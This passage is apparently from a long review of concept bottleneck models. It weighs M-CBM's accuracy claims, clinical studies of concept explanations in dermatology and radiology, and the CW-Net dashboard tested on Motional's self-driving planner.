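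The rerun also weakens the ROC-AUC comparison. With InternVL3.5, M-CBM's average fell to 74.49% on birds, 74.36% on skin lesions and 70.97% on ImageNet. On skin lesions that is only one point above VLG-CBM-CA, so nearly all of M-CBM's lead there could come from GPT-4.1. On birds, M-CBM still leads by 12 points, down from 28. Some of that remaining lead may arise because its concepts are easier for the backbone to detect, as the researchers expected, but the way M-CBM selects its test pictures could also contribute.

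The InternVL3.5 figures may be more relevant to a hospital that can't send patients' pictures to an outside company. MIT News reported that the team plans to use a larger multimodal model to label more pictures. Newer models, including open-weight ones, may well narrow the gap, but they would need to be tested with M-CBM.

### Other published accuracy figures

M-CBM is the most accurate method in De Santis and colleagues' tests, but other concept bottleneck models have higher published accuracies. Cagliyan et al. (2026) collected results from many methods in *Caption Bottleneck Models*, including two that use vision transformers. HybridCBM reached 83.67% on ImageNet and 84.25% on birds, and CBM-Suite reached 81.56% and 86.73%. All four figures are higher than those of the black-box networks that M-CBM started from.

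Accuracy is hard to compare across papers. Cagliyan et al.'s table groups methods by type of bottleneck, not by how many concepts they use, and its backbones differ. Such differences can give the same method very different scores. Cagliyan et al. list Label-free CBM at 58.60% on birds, close to the 58.08% in De Santis and colleagues' test, but *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) lists it at 74.06%.

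However, *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* reports a higher ImageNet accuracy, 81.7%, with at most five concepts behind each class score. That limit is not identical to an NCC of 5, and much of the difference in accuracy may come from the backbone. The result still suggests that M-CBM's 72.18% reflects its fairly old ResNet as well as the accuracy lost by making a model interpretable.

Accuracy on birds is an especially poor measure of whether concepts work. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* reports 72.09% accuracy for a model using just 16 of the standard bird attributes. Saralajew and colleagues gave a classifier the crowdworkers' own labels for each photograph, and it was only 37.5% accurate. The 16-attribute model's scores must therefore contain far more information about the species than those labels do, whether from visible differences of degree or from leakage.

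Saralajew and colleagues also measured how much accuracy depends on detectors that can use the whole picture. They trained a simple classifier to identify the species from different models' concept scores. It was 72% accurate with scores from an ordinary ResNet50, but only 43% accurate when each score could depend only on a small patch. They did not test M-CBM, whose concepts are different, but its detectors also use features from the whole picture. The researchers warn against reading much into differences in accuracy on this collection, and M-CBM's lead on birds is under five points.

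### Comparing the explanations themselves

Accuracy and ROC-AUC don't measure whether one method's explanations are more useful than another's. The concepts are hard to compare directly because each method has its own list. In *CBX-Bench*, Karadag, Oklan and colleagues (2026) instead asked people which of two explanations better supported a prediction for the same picture. Each explanation listed up to five concepts with their contributions. The participants, mostly students, made 2,700 judgments on 900 comparisons of Label-free CBM, the original VLG-CBM and CBM-Suite.

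All three participants agreed on only 31% of the comparisons, and another 12% had no majority. The team then built an automatic judge from five open-weight multimodal models, each of which rates an explanation from 1 to 9. The sum of their ratings matched people's clear preferences 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is accurate enough to detect large differences between methods over many pictures, but not to judge a single explanation.

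Karadag and colleagues have scored five methods so far, not including M-CBM, and invite other researchers to submit theirs. Submitting M-CBM would test the claim that it gives better explanations. De Santis and colleagues support that claim only with selected examples. The submission would not test whether the explanations are faithful, because people can judge whether "black mask across eyes" suits a photograph but not whether the detector responded to the mask.

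### Replications and other networks

M-CBM appears in the ICLR 2026 proceedings, and its code is public. No other team seems to have published a replication or a direct comparison with it, so all the evidence on its accuracy comes from the team that developed it. Stammer and colleagues compared their own method, AnyBottle, which is one of the closest to M-CBM, with Label-free CBM, DN-CBM and two others, but not with M-CBM.

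Similar work gives some indirect support for the general approach, but it doesn't confirm M-CBM's particular results. *Concepts from Representations*, which came out two months before the M-CBM preprint, also uses a sparse autoencoder to extract concepts from an image network and a multimodal model to name them. Unlike M-CBM, it has a language model score each proposed concept on whether it is visible, helps to distinguish classes and avoids shortcuts such as the background. The pipeline then drops concepts with low scores.

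The evidence for the claim in MIT News that the technique can convert any pretrained vision model comes from three ResNets, one with 11.7 million parameters and two with 25.6 million each. The comparison also included a CLIP vision transformer with 86.2 million parameters, but only as a backbone for DN-CBM.

Little in the method depends on ResNets. It needs a list of features for each picture, enough pictures to train an autoencoder, and classes to predict. The new layers are small, adding only 0.2 million parameters to the bird model and 8.1 million to the ImageNet one. For a vision transformer, the main change would probably be to the step that highlights parts of a picture for naming, which relies on a ResNet's feature maps. AnyBottle works with a transformer backbone, so autoencoder concepts can support accurate classification there too. But De Santis and colleagues had to adjust the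 autoencoder for each backbone they tried, so the claim that the method works with any backbone is still a prediction. The published method only classifies whole pictures, and a system that locates objects or controls something would need a different final layer.

### Concept bottlenecks in language models

Other researchers have built concept bottlenecks for text. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) describes models from 2024 that classify text through concepts proposed by a language model, and larger "Concept Bottleneck LLMs" from 2025 that use concepts to classify text or control what a model writes. AnyBottle is closer to M-CBM because it starts from an already trained network. With Google's language model Gemma as the frozen backbone, AnyBottle classified news articles by topic with 90.4% accuracy using about 94 autoencoder units, and sentences in medical abstracts by role with 76.0% accuracy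 using about 100. Both results were within 0.2 percentage points of a black-box classifier on the same backbone.

Generating text is a much larger task than choosing among a few topics. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), released in February, is a language model with 8 billion parameters that its developers trained with concepts from the start. Its internal features are a sum of three parts:

- about 33,000 concepts that the developers defined and supervised;
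- about 100,000 concepts that the model discovered during training;
- a residual for whatever the concepts leave out.

Each part contributes to the next word through a linear layer, so contributions add up much as in M-CBM, and a user can raise or lower a concept while the model writes. Guide Labs reports that concepts supply over 84% of the contribution to each word fragment, and that removing the residual has only a small effect on several benchmarks. Its detectors for the supervised concepts have an ROC-AUC of 96.2%. The model used less computing power than Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek 7B, both from 2023, and outperformed them on average over seven benchmarks.

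*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), the fuller technical account, states that earlier designs of this kind used far fewer concepts and sets a goal of millions. So concept layers can work at the scale of a small modern language model, at least when they are part of its training. This doesn't establish that M-CBM could convert an existing language model to use them.

The 84% figure needs the same caution as M-CBM's accuracy at high NCC. Steerling has more than 130,000 concepts, almost certainly many more than it has features, so the concept scores could carry nearly all of the model's information, whatever the concepts are named. The residual does have one advantage over M-CBM's design, because it shows users how much of a prediction the model does not assign to any concept.

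## Concept explanations in medical diagnosis

De Santis and colleagues published M-CBM's explanation of one melanoma beside explanations from three competing methods. The table lists the main concepts behind each prediction, with M-CBM's long concept names shortened.

| Method | Diagnosis and confidence | Main concepts and contributions |
|---|---|---|
| M-CBM | melanoma, 70% | irregular dark blotches with asymmetric borders (+5.0); NOT uniform brown pigmentation (+1.03); blue-white veil (+0.76); clustered dots and globules (+0.75) |
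| VLG-CBM-CA | melanoma, 45% | cancer (+1.17); redness (+0.75); NOT sun-damaged skin (−0.19); scaly or rough patches (+0.14); NOT scaly or crusted surface (−0.12) |
| Label-free CBM | vascular lesion, 54% | NOT dryness or scaling (+1.16); NOT hair follicles (+1.09); NOT bleeding (−0.38) |
| DN-CBM | melanoma, 17% | magnesium (+0.05); ted (+0.03) |

M-CBM's explanation is the only one of the four that a dermatologist could usefully check against the picture. The Label-free model's main reasons are all features it marked as absent. VLG-CBM-CA's explanation lists scaly patches as present and a scaly surface as absent. DN-CBM's confidence is barely above 14%, the probability of each diagnosis if all seven were equally likely.

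### How the concepts compare with dermatologists' criteria

Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, compiled a list of features that distinguish melanomas from nevi (common moles). Three of M-CBM's four main concepts have a rough counterpart on it:

| M-CBM's concept | Nearest feature on the list |
|---|---|
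| irregular dark blotches with asymmetric borders | an off-centre area without structure (melanoma) |
| NOT uniform brown pigmentation | a single pattern and a single colour (nevus, so its absence fits melanoma) |
| blue-white veil | none under that name, though dermatologists associate it with melanoma |
| clustered dots and globules | black dots or globules near the edge (melanoma) |

M-CBM's concepts match the listed features only loosely. Two of those features depend on where in the lesion they appear, but M-CBM's concept names don't mention position. Its detectors also have little information about position because they use image features averaged over the whole picture.

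The first concept is a bigger problem because it supplies two-thirds of the evidence. Its full name also includes varied pigmentation. On the dermatologists' list, an asymmetric mixture of patterns or colours points to a nevus if there is no other sign of melanoma. A dermatologist could therefore agree that this lesion is asymmetric and varied in colour but still want other evidence before diagnosing melanoma.

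GPT-4.1 wrote the concept names, so their professional vocabulary is not evidence that the detectors work as a dermatologist would expect. The M-CBM paper does not include a test with clinicians, so the evidence on whether such explanations help comes from other systems.

### Accuracy beyond the AI's prediction

To measure the effect of explanations, a study has to compare clinicians' accuracy with the AI's prediction alone and with an explanation added. Chanda and colleagues did this with 116 clinicians. First, 14 dermatologists labelled 3,611 lesion images with features from the list. The researchers then trained a model to detect those features and had it diagnose melanoma whenever it found at least two signs of melanoma. The clinicians diagnosed lesions without AI, then with the model's prediction, and finally with the prediction and the detected features, which the system also located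 on the image.

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison with 76 dermatologists while tracking their eye movements. Each dermatologist diagnosed 16 lesions, half of them melanomas, first with the AI's prediction alone and then with an explanation.

| Balanced accuracy | 2024 study | 2025 study |
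|---|---|---|
| The AI alone | 81% | 86.5% |
| Clinicians without AI | 66.2% | not tested |
| Clinicians with the AI's prediction | 72.3% | 79.9% |
| Clinicians with prediction and explanation | 73.2% | 82.7% |
| **Gain from the explanation, in points** | **0.9 (p = 0.34)** | **2.8 (p = 0.013)** |

The gain in 2024 was too small to distinguish from chance. In 2025 it was statistically significant but modest, at about one extra correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists. With explanations, 34 dermatologists did better, 20 did worse and 22 did the same. The researchers suggest that the result improved because the AI was more accurate, it showed only its highest-confidence explanation, and the dermatologists did not also have to rate their confidence and trust.

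The explanations may not be the only reason the dermatologists became more accurate. The dermatologists always saw them on their second look at the same lesions, so practice could have helped. The researchers think memory had little effect, because other studies have found that doctors are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before. The AI was also more accurate than the dermatologists, at least on its own test images, so their accuracy would probably have risen even if the explanations merely persuaded them to agree with it more often.

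The 2025 system was also not a strict concept bottleneck. So that it could train on images without feature labels, it had an output that predicted the diagnosis directly, alongside the one that predicted the features. The displayed features therefore did not fully determine the diagnosis. Dermatologists may benefit from having relevant features pointed out even if the AI did not base its answer on them, so the result is weak evidence for M-CBM's stricter design.

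Saliency maps have produced a larger gain in at least one study. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) cites an experiment by Julian Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists looked for lung lesions on chest x-rays. The radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with saliency maps than with the AI's predictions alone. A map may be enough when the main difficulty is finding the lesion.

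Two studies from 2026 found clear benefits from AI assistance but can't isolate the effect of explanations:

- Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis*, had eight radiologists assess 300 cases alone and, more than two weeks later, with an AI system called IBUS. The share of cancers they identified rose from 67.9% to 74.0%, while the share of benign lesions they identified hardly changed (83.0% and 83.6%).
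- *A Breast Vision Pathology Foundation Model for Real-world Clinical Utility* (2026) reports a randomised crossover study of breast pathology, in which every reader worked both with and without AI, four weeks apart. AI assistance raised balanced accuracy from 88.5% to 95.1% and cut the average reading time from 158 to 133 seconds.

Neither comparison included AI predictions without explanations, so the predictions alone might have produced the same gains.

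Studies also disagree about which clinicians benefit most from explanations. In the 2024 melanoma study, clinicians with more experience examining magnified skin images gained slightly more, but the 2025 study found no such relationship. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites earlier research in which less experienced clinicians benefited most and experts did not benefit significantly. The studies measured experience differently, which may explain some of the disagreement. Hospitals can't yet assume that explanations will help junior doctors most.

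### Catching the AI's errors

Wrong advice from an AI can do serious harm. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggested ratings they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The suggestions were simulated, and 12 of the last 40 were wrong, so the effect in a hospital could be quite different.

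In the 2024 melanoma study, concept explanations did not help clinicians reject the AI's wrong predictions. When the AI was wrong, clinicians agreed with it 63% of the time if they saw only its prediction and 67.9% of the time if they also saw an explanation. The increase was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 point less agreement to 11 points more, so the explanations may have done no harm, but any benefit was probably no more than a point or so.

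Other studies are more encouraging. In Senoner and colleagues' experiment, radiologists with saliency maps were more likely to follow correct predictions and to overrule wrong ones. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, describes another study in which explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice. But the review also found that clinicians sometimes relied too much on the AI, particularly when they found an explanation very reassuring. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* describes a related "white box paradox", in which a persuasive explanation leads clinicians to trust wrong advice.

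A list of concepts may be hard to use for catching errors because a diagnosis can be correct even when one of the concepts behind it is false. *ReCAP* (2026) studies models that consult concepts one at a time before reaching a diagnosis. With the strongest earlier method, an average of 27% of correct diagnoses across five datasets relied on at least one wrongly predicted concept, so a doctor who rejected every diagnosis based on a false concept would discard these correct ones too. The new method reduced the share to 9.6%.

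Doctors also disagree about which features are present. In the 2024 melanoma study, the average overlap between two clinicians' lists of features for the same lesion was only 0.28, where 1 means identical lists. The overlap between the clinicians' lists and the AI's was 0.27. Chanda and colleagues present this as strong alignment. But if dermatologists often choose different features from one another, their disagreement with the AI's list is weak evidence that the AI has made a mistake, and errors like M-CBM's misread lesion would be harder to catch.

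### Confidence and trust

In the 2024 melanoma study, explanations raised clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12% and their trust in the AI by about 18%, compared with the prediction alone. Accuracy hardly changed, so most of the added confidence did not reflect better performance.

The added trust also did not vary with the AI's confidence. Clinicians' trust scores averaged 6.95 when the system displayed high confidence in its prediction and 6.96 when it displayed low confidence. Trust was slightly higher when the AI's features overlapped more with the clinician's own, but the correlation was only 0.09.

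*Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* cites a systematic review that found explanations had mixed effects on trust. Clear and clinically relevant explanations could increase trust, while confusing or demanding ones could have no effect or reduce it. Some clinicians say they are sceptical of AI advice but follow it in practice, so their own reports can be misleading.

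A displayed confidence score can also affect decisions. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tested 28 healthcare professionals on breast cancer decisions. High scores increased trust but led to over-reliance and lower accuracy. Low scores made participants slower and less likely to agree with the AI. If a clinic showed M-CBM's confidence beside its list of concepts, it would need to test how both affect decisions.

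### Expert-defined concepts in medical models

In *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection*, Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025) compared two concept-based models on chest x-rays. Their own model, XpertXAI, learned concepts that radiologists had chosen, while XCBs found its concepts automatically in radiology reports.

The researchers checked each model's concepts against those in the written report for the same x-ray. Precision is the share of a model's concepts that were in the report, and recall is the share of the report's concepts that the model found.

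| | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| XpertXAI, concepts from radiologists | 77.2% | 88.2% |
| XCBs, concepts found automatically | 59.8% | 85.4% |

The automatic method found almost as many of the reported concepts as XpertXAI but added more that were not in the report. The test favoured XpertXAI, which had trained on concepts extracted with the same phrase lists. A single radiologist also scored explanations for 60 x-rays, preferring XpertXAI's and giving most saliency maps and similar image-based explanations the lowest score.

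Experts can also decide which concepts should count towards which disease. Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2026), in *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, had a radiologist mark the link between each of 11 concepts and six labels, five diseases and "no relevant finding", as strong, weak or absent. Their model, XpertCausal, treats diseases as causes of the concepts:

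P(concept k is present) = 1 − (1 − λₖ) Πⱼ (1 − ηⱼₖ)

Here ηⱼₖ is the strength of the link from disease j to concept k, and the product covers the diseases that the patient has. λₖ allows for causes outside the model. In an invented example, λ is 0.1 for "opacities" and the link strengths are 0.6 for pneumonia and 0.3 for heart failure. Pneumonia alone gives a probability of 1 − 0.9 × 0.4, or 64%. Both diseases together give 1 − 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.7, or about 75%. To make a diagnosis, the model uses Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each combination of diseases is given the concepts it detected.

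| Model | ROC-AUC for diagnosis |
|---|---|
| XpertCausal, links set by a radiologist | 79.7% |
| Same design, links learned from data | 76.3% |
| XpertXAI, a decision tree on the same concepts | 73.6% |
| Ordinary network without concepts | 68.3% |

The radiologist's links improved accuracy and prevented some strange associations. Without them, the model learned a substantial link from pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, to the concept "unremarkable". The large lead over the ordinary network calls for more caution because the researchers extracted both the concepts and the diagnoses from the same written reports, which probably made the diagnoses easier to predict from the concepts.

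M-CBM's final layer also learns its links from data, so a similar check could help. A dermatologist could remove implausible links, such as those between skin tone and moles, and the researchers could then refit the remaining weights.

Expert-defined concepts need not reduce accuracy. In the 2024 melanoma study, the concept-based model had a balanced accuracy of 81%, compared with 80% for an ordinary network. However, these concepts require a lot of expert work. For IBUS, radiologists described lesions from 9,941 patients using standard terms for properties such as shape and margin. In the reader study, the radiologists also had to supply these descriptions for each new case. M-CBM avoids most of that work, but someone still has to check whether its concepts make medical sense.

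### Whether validation matters more than explanation

Chanda and colleagues discuss an argument by Ghassemi and colleagues, who doubt that medical AI needs explanations. Ghassemi's group argues that thorough testing, on both the developers' own data and outside data, can address concerns about reliability without the problems that explanations introduce. Patients already benefit from treatments that trials have shown to work, even when doctors don't fully understand how.

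Melanoma research gives this view some support. *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis* did not evaluate any explanations, but found that an AI system outperformed dermatologists at several German centres. In the 2025 eye-tracking study, the AI's balanced accuracy fell from 86.5% on the main test images to 76.9% on images from a clinic that the researchers had kept out of training. This drop illustrates why outside testing matters, because an explanation for a single lesion would not have revealed it.

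The main reply is that validation measures average performance, while a doctor has to decide about one patient. Hatherley and colleagues raise the concern that doctors may be unable to justify following a black-box medical AI, detect bias in it, or resolve a disagreement with it. Chanda and colleagues add that models can pick up accidental cues, such as rulers or surgical marks on the skin. An explanation that revealed such a cue would give a doctor good reason to ignore that prediction, however accurate the model is on average.

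Hatherley and colleagues also reject the demand that an explanation match the model's exact reasoning. People rely on human experts' explanations even though these often don't match how the experts reached their judgments. This is a fair point about usefulness, and the 2025 melanoma result is consistent with it. But a doctor can't question a fixed list of concepts the way they can question a colleague. To reduce over-reliance on the AI, Hatherley and colleagues suggest requiring doctors to record their own judgment before they see the AI's.

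The evidence so far favours putting validation first. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a scoping review, compared four commonly studied influences on how well clinicians work with AI. The AI's correctness and clinicians' existing attitudes towards AI had more consistent effects than explainability or clinicians' expertise.

M-CBM's balanced accuracy on skin lesions is about five points below that of the original black-box network. In the two melanoma studies, explanations improved clinicians' accuracy by only one to three points. The explanations might therefore not make up for the lost accuracy, although the figures are not directly comparable because clinicians don't follow every prediction. A trial could test this by randomly assigning dermatologists to use either the black-box model or M-CBM with its explanations, then comparing how many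 melanomas each group missed and how often each group overruled the AI's errors.

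## Concept explanations in self-driving cars

The M-CBM announcement named self-driving cars as a possible use, but De Santis and colleagues did not test the method on driving data. Better evidence on concept explanations in driving comes from a separate system, the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), which researchers at MIT and the self-driving company Motional published in *Nature* on 2 September 2026. The lead author, Eoin Kenny, is a former MIT postdoc. Seven of the nine authors worked at Motional, which also supplied the test vehicle.

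### How CW-Net fits into a planner

The planner is the part of a self-driving car's software that decides what the car does next. MIT AeroAstro's announcement of CW-Net, *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, describes planners built from deep networks. These planners condense camera and lidar data into a summary of the car's surroundings, then output a trajectory for the car. The summary is hard for people to interpret, much like the features of an image classifier.

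CW-Net adds a concept classifier in the middle of this process. The classifier turns the summary into a score for each concept, such as "close to cyclist" or "approaching stopped vehicle". According to The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, the main version feeds these scores into the final stage, which rates possible trajectories. A dashboard shows the scores as the car moves.

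The researchers trained the classifier on 130 million driving scenes, each labelled with several concepts. This is about 100 times the number of training images in ImageNet. They also trained CW-Net to copy the existing planner's decisions, so that adding the concepts would change the driving as little as possible.

Momchil Tomov, a Motional researcher and one of the paper's two senior authors, wrote the company's account, *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026). Tomov reports a difference of less than 1% in driving capability between CW-Net and top driving algorithms, but doesn't say how the team measured it. An average that close could still hide rare situations in which CW-Net drives worse, and these matter a great deal in driving.

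### What "causally faithful" means

Kenny and Tomov both call CW-Net's explanations causally faithful. They mean that the concepts lie on the path from the sensors to the trajectory, so the dashboard shows numbers that the planner used. A system that describes the car's behaviour in words afterwards could give a plausible reason that had no effect on the decision. Tomov goes further and writes that the final stage acts only on the concepts, so if the car brakes, a concept triggered it.

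Information leakage can undermine this claim, as in any concept bottleneck, and driving makes leakage likely. "Close to cyclist" doesn't specify which side the cyclist is on or how fast they are moving, and both affect the right path. If the final stage uses only concept scores but still drives almost exactly like the original planner, the scores probably encode some of that detail.

*Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026) tested the claim made for CW-Net on two simulated tasks, a driving game and a formation flight in which one aircraft follows another. Julie Shah, the other senior author on the CW-Net paper, also worked on this one.

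In the flight task, the pursuing aircraft is in either "lead pursuit" or "lag pursuit" of its target, and it either climbs or dives. Two of the four concepts are therefore always present. The researchers matched similar situations that differed in one of these choices, such as climbing instead of diving. They then swapped concept scores between the matched situations, a group at a time, and recorded how far the aircraft's controls moved. Each concept's share of the effect is

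shareⱼ = |effectⱼ| / Σₖ |effectₖ|

When the only change is from climbing to diving, "lag pursuit" is absent both before and after, so swapping its score should have no effect. The table shows the results for an aircraft that was climbing in lead pursuit. CCW-Net is the researchers' own redesign of CW-Net.

| Concept | Present? | Share of effect, CW-Net | Share of effect, CCW-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
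| lead pursuit | yes | 30.5% | 62.8% |
| climb | yes | 10.6% | 32.0% |
| lag pursuit | no | 41.0% | 4.6% |
| dive | no | 17.8% | 0.6% |

In CW-Net, the absent concepts supplied more than half of the effect. The present concepts supplied 50.0% on average over all four combinations, and 33.1% in the driving game, where one of three concepts is present at a time. Both figures are about what we would expect if the effect were spread evenly over all the concepts, present or not. Yet CW-Net recognised the concepts with 90–98% accuracy, and on the flight task it scored 0.998 out of 1 on a standard measure of whether each score tracks a single concept. Neither check would have revealed the problem.

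A concept's absence can be a legitimate reason, as with the "NOT" entries in M-CBM's explanations, but it can't explain the flight results. A concept that is absent from both situations can affect the controls only through finer differences in its score, which is information leakage.

CCW-Net shrinks an absent concept to zero, so it adds nothing to the output. Its training also penalises violations of three rules. In the formulas, h(0) is the output with every concept switched off, and Δⱼ is the change in output when concept j alone is switched on.

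- **Necessity:** replacing an absent concept with a version in which it is present should leave the output unchanged.
- **Sufficiency:** the present concepts alone should produce the expert's action Y, so h(0) + Σ Δⱼ = Y, summed over the concepts that are present.
- **Independence:** the separate effects of all the concepts should add up to the total effect.

With these changes, the concepts that were present accounted for 94.5% of the effect in the flight task and 89.8% in the driving game. Most of the improvement came from the new architecture, since the shares were already 88.1% and 87.5% without the penalties. The necessity rule trains the model not to react when someone switches on an absent concept, so if a user added a cyclist that the system had missed, the correction might have little effect.

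The redesign also copied the driving less closely. In the driving game, its error was 0.042, compared with 0.0015 for CW-Net, although both could complete the track. On the flight task, the two errors were nearly equal (0.125 and 0.122), so better explanations don't always come with a larger error.

Rountree and colleagues' results show that even when a model uses concepts to reach a decision, a concept can score high without being the reason for that decision. However, they did not test Motional's planner, and tasks with three or four concepts are much simpler than city traffic.

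### Two unexpected stops

In one of Motional's tests, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone. The operator blamed the cone, but the car still stopped after the researchers removed it. The dashboard pointed to "approaching stopped vehicle", and Tomov concludes that the planner was "hallucinating" a vehicle because of its training data.

Removing the cone ruled out the operator's explanation, but it didn't show that the dashboard's explanation was correct. CW-Net can only report concepts on its list, so if the planner had reacted to something unlisted, such as a marking on the track, the nearest listed concept might have scored high instead. The researchers could check this by manually lowering the "stopped vehicle" score and seeing whether the planned trajectory continued past the spot.

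In the other, more serious case, the car consistently stopped when it approached a cyclist, and the safety driver assumed that it was responding to the cyclist. But the driver noticed that the score for "close to cyclist" was low and became more cautious. Later analysis found that the planner had chosen a trajectory that would have caused a collision, and that a backup braking system had stopped the car.

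The accounts differ on what went wrong. MIT AeroAstro describes a model that wasn't properly configured to detect the cyclist. The Rundown is more precise: the car's perception system had detected the cyclist, but the experimental planner wasn't set up to use that information. This matters for display design, because a screen that showed only detected objects would have included the cyclist and so supported the driver's mistaken belief. It would have been more useful to show that the planner was ignoring the cyclist.

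The dashboard didn't identify the backup brakes, which took further investigation. It gave the driver a reason to doubt a stop that looked safe.

Both cases involved an earlier, experimental planner that Motional knew had notable gaps. Those gaps made it a good subject for a demonstration, but a dashboard may help less with a planner whose faults are rarer or harder to describe briefly.

### How well people predicted the car

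MIT AeroAstro reports that CW-Net helped the safety driver predict the car's behaviour in surprising situations on a private track. The larger tests took place online:

- One study had 39 participants, nine of them experts from Motional and 30 of them non-experts.
- A separate study of situational awareness analysed 99 people who had passed attention checks. It compared concept explanations with information about the car's speed and steering.

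The explanations helped people predict the car's behaviour, and in the 99-person study this included surprising events. MIT AeroAstro calls the online improvement significant, but neither it nor Tomov nor The Rundown gives a figure for how much better people predicted the car, so readers can't judge whether the difference would matter on the road.

Showing speed and steering to people who didn't see the concepts was a sensible comparison, because they still had something extra to look at. But speed and steering mostly describe what the car is already doing. Comparing the concepts with a display of detected objects and the planned path would be a harder test, and that display is closer to what a carmaker might otherwise install.

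The online studies used real driving situations from Las Vegas. Tomov writes that the team deployed CW-Net on a self-driving vehicle to collect data on a private track and on public roads around the city. According to The Rundown, a person, rather than the planner, was driving when the team made the road recordings for the 99-person study. The examples of people supervising a car under the planner's control come from the track.

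### How CW-Net compares with M-CBM

| | M-CBM | CW-Net |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the concepts | units found in the trained classifier, named by GPT-4.1 | a list fixed in advance, with labelled scenes |
| Output must pass through the concepts | yes | yes, in the main design |
| Final stage learns to match | the correct class | the existing planner's decisions |
| Performance lost | 3.0 to 6.6 points at an NCC of 5 | less than 1%, by Motional's account |
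| Tests with people | none | track tests with a safety driver; online studies of 39 and 99 people |

The performance figures for CW-Net and M-CBM measure different things, so they don't show that CW-Net has the better design. M-CBM's figures also come from models with a strict limit on the number of concepts. A model whose concept scores carry more hidden information can imitate the original model more closely, as the driving game results suggest.

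The cyclist case is a good argument for fixing at least some concepts in advance. If a planner receives no information about cyclists, M-CBM's autoencoder will probably find no cyclist unit in its features, and the explanation will never mention cyclists. A driver who sees a cyclist can notice a low score beside "close to cyclist" much more easily than a missing entry.

The cone case, by contrast, favors drawing concepts from the planner, since that method might have found a concept for whatever triggered the stop even if no engineer had thought to list it. Engineers could combine the two approaches, using a fixed list for hazards that every planner must handle and discovered concepts for unexpected behavior.

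### What M-CBM would need for driving

M-CBM classifies single images, but "approaching stopped vehicle" describes motion, and one image can't show whether the gap to the car in front is closing. To detect such concepts, the backbone would have to process a sequence of camera and lidar data, and the autoencoder would have to work on the resulting features. The researchers would also need a language model that can name and label short clips, and a way to give it lidar data.

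Position is another problem, because M-CBM's detectors use features averaged over the whole picture. That may be acceptable for naming a bird, but a car's planner has to distinguish a pedestrian on the pavement from one in the lane. The detectors would need features that preserve position, or separate concepts for different positions.

The final layer would also have to change, because a car's planner might not choose from a fixed list of classes. If the planner always picked from the same set of trajectories, each trajectory could serve as a class. Otherwise, the layer would have to combine the concept scores with the shape and speed of each candidate trajectory, and the explanation would no longer be a simple sum. Training would need a different measure of error too, because steering into a cyclist is a worse mistake than braking slightly early.

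Labels might need more care than they get in M-CBM. When Rountree and colleagues corrupted 10% of the concept labels, the share of the effect carried by present concepts fell from 97.3% to 71.6% in the flight task and from 75.3% to 61.8% in the driving game, though concept accuracy hardly changed. Labelling only a tenth of the data lowered the share by just 4 points in the flight task and raised it slightly in the driving game. Their model isn't M-CBM, but the result suggests that a labelling budget is better spent on fewer, more reliable labels.

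Computing speed is probably the smallest obstacle, since M-CBM's added layers are tiny. Reading speed is a bigger obstacle, because a driver has to take in the concepts at a glance as their scores change, while a doctor can study five of them for a minute. Some of M-CBM's skin-lesion concepts have names that would be too long to use on a dashboard.

### Predicting a mistake and preventing a crash

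To prevent a crash, a driver has to see the relevant score, understand it and act before the car reaches the hazard. CW-Net's studies tested whether people could anticipate the car's behaviour, and The Rundown notes that nobody has established whether the system reduces crashes. It also cites the researchers' project page, which describes CW-Net as a proof of concept tested in limited scenarios with one type of planner. The page's other cautions are that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities and that any production display would have to avoid distracting them.

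Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested drivers' behavior more directly in *From Awareness to Intent*. They put 48 people in a driving simulator with a display projected into their view of the road, and studied silent failures, in which a driver-assistance system misreads the road but carries on without asking the driver to take over. Showing what the system had detected and what it planned to do improved takeovers, which the researchers attribute to better awareness of the situation. A similar experiment with CW-Net's concepts could measure whether people brake sooner and have fewer collisions.

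Too much information can also do harm. *Why Human-Aware Systems Can be the Future of Safer Driving*, from MIT's transportation and logistics centre (CTL), discusses recent fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise driver-assistance system and warns about distraction in increasingly high-tech cabins. Pnina Gershon's research at the centre involves systems that monitor drivers and guide their attention in real time. A car could apply this approach to concept explanations by hiding the concept scores until one conflicts with data from its other sensors. In the cyclist case, the car would have alerted the driver when its perception system had detected a cyclist but the planner's score stayed low.

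In its current form, CW-Net is most useful to engineers. They can replay a stop as often as they like, compare the scores with the sensor data and change the planner. A safety driver has less time, but is trained, is already watching the road and can take control.

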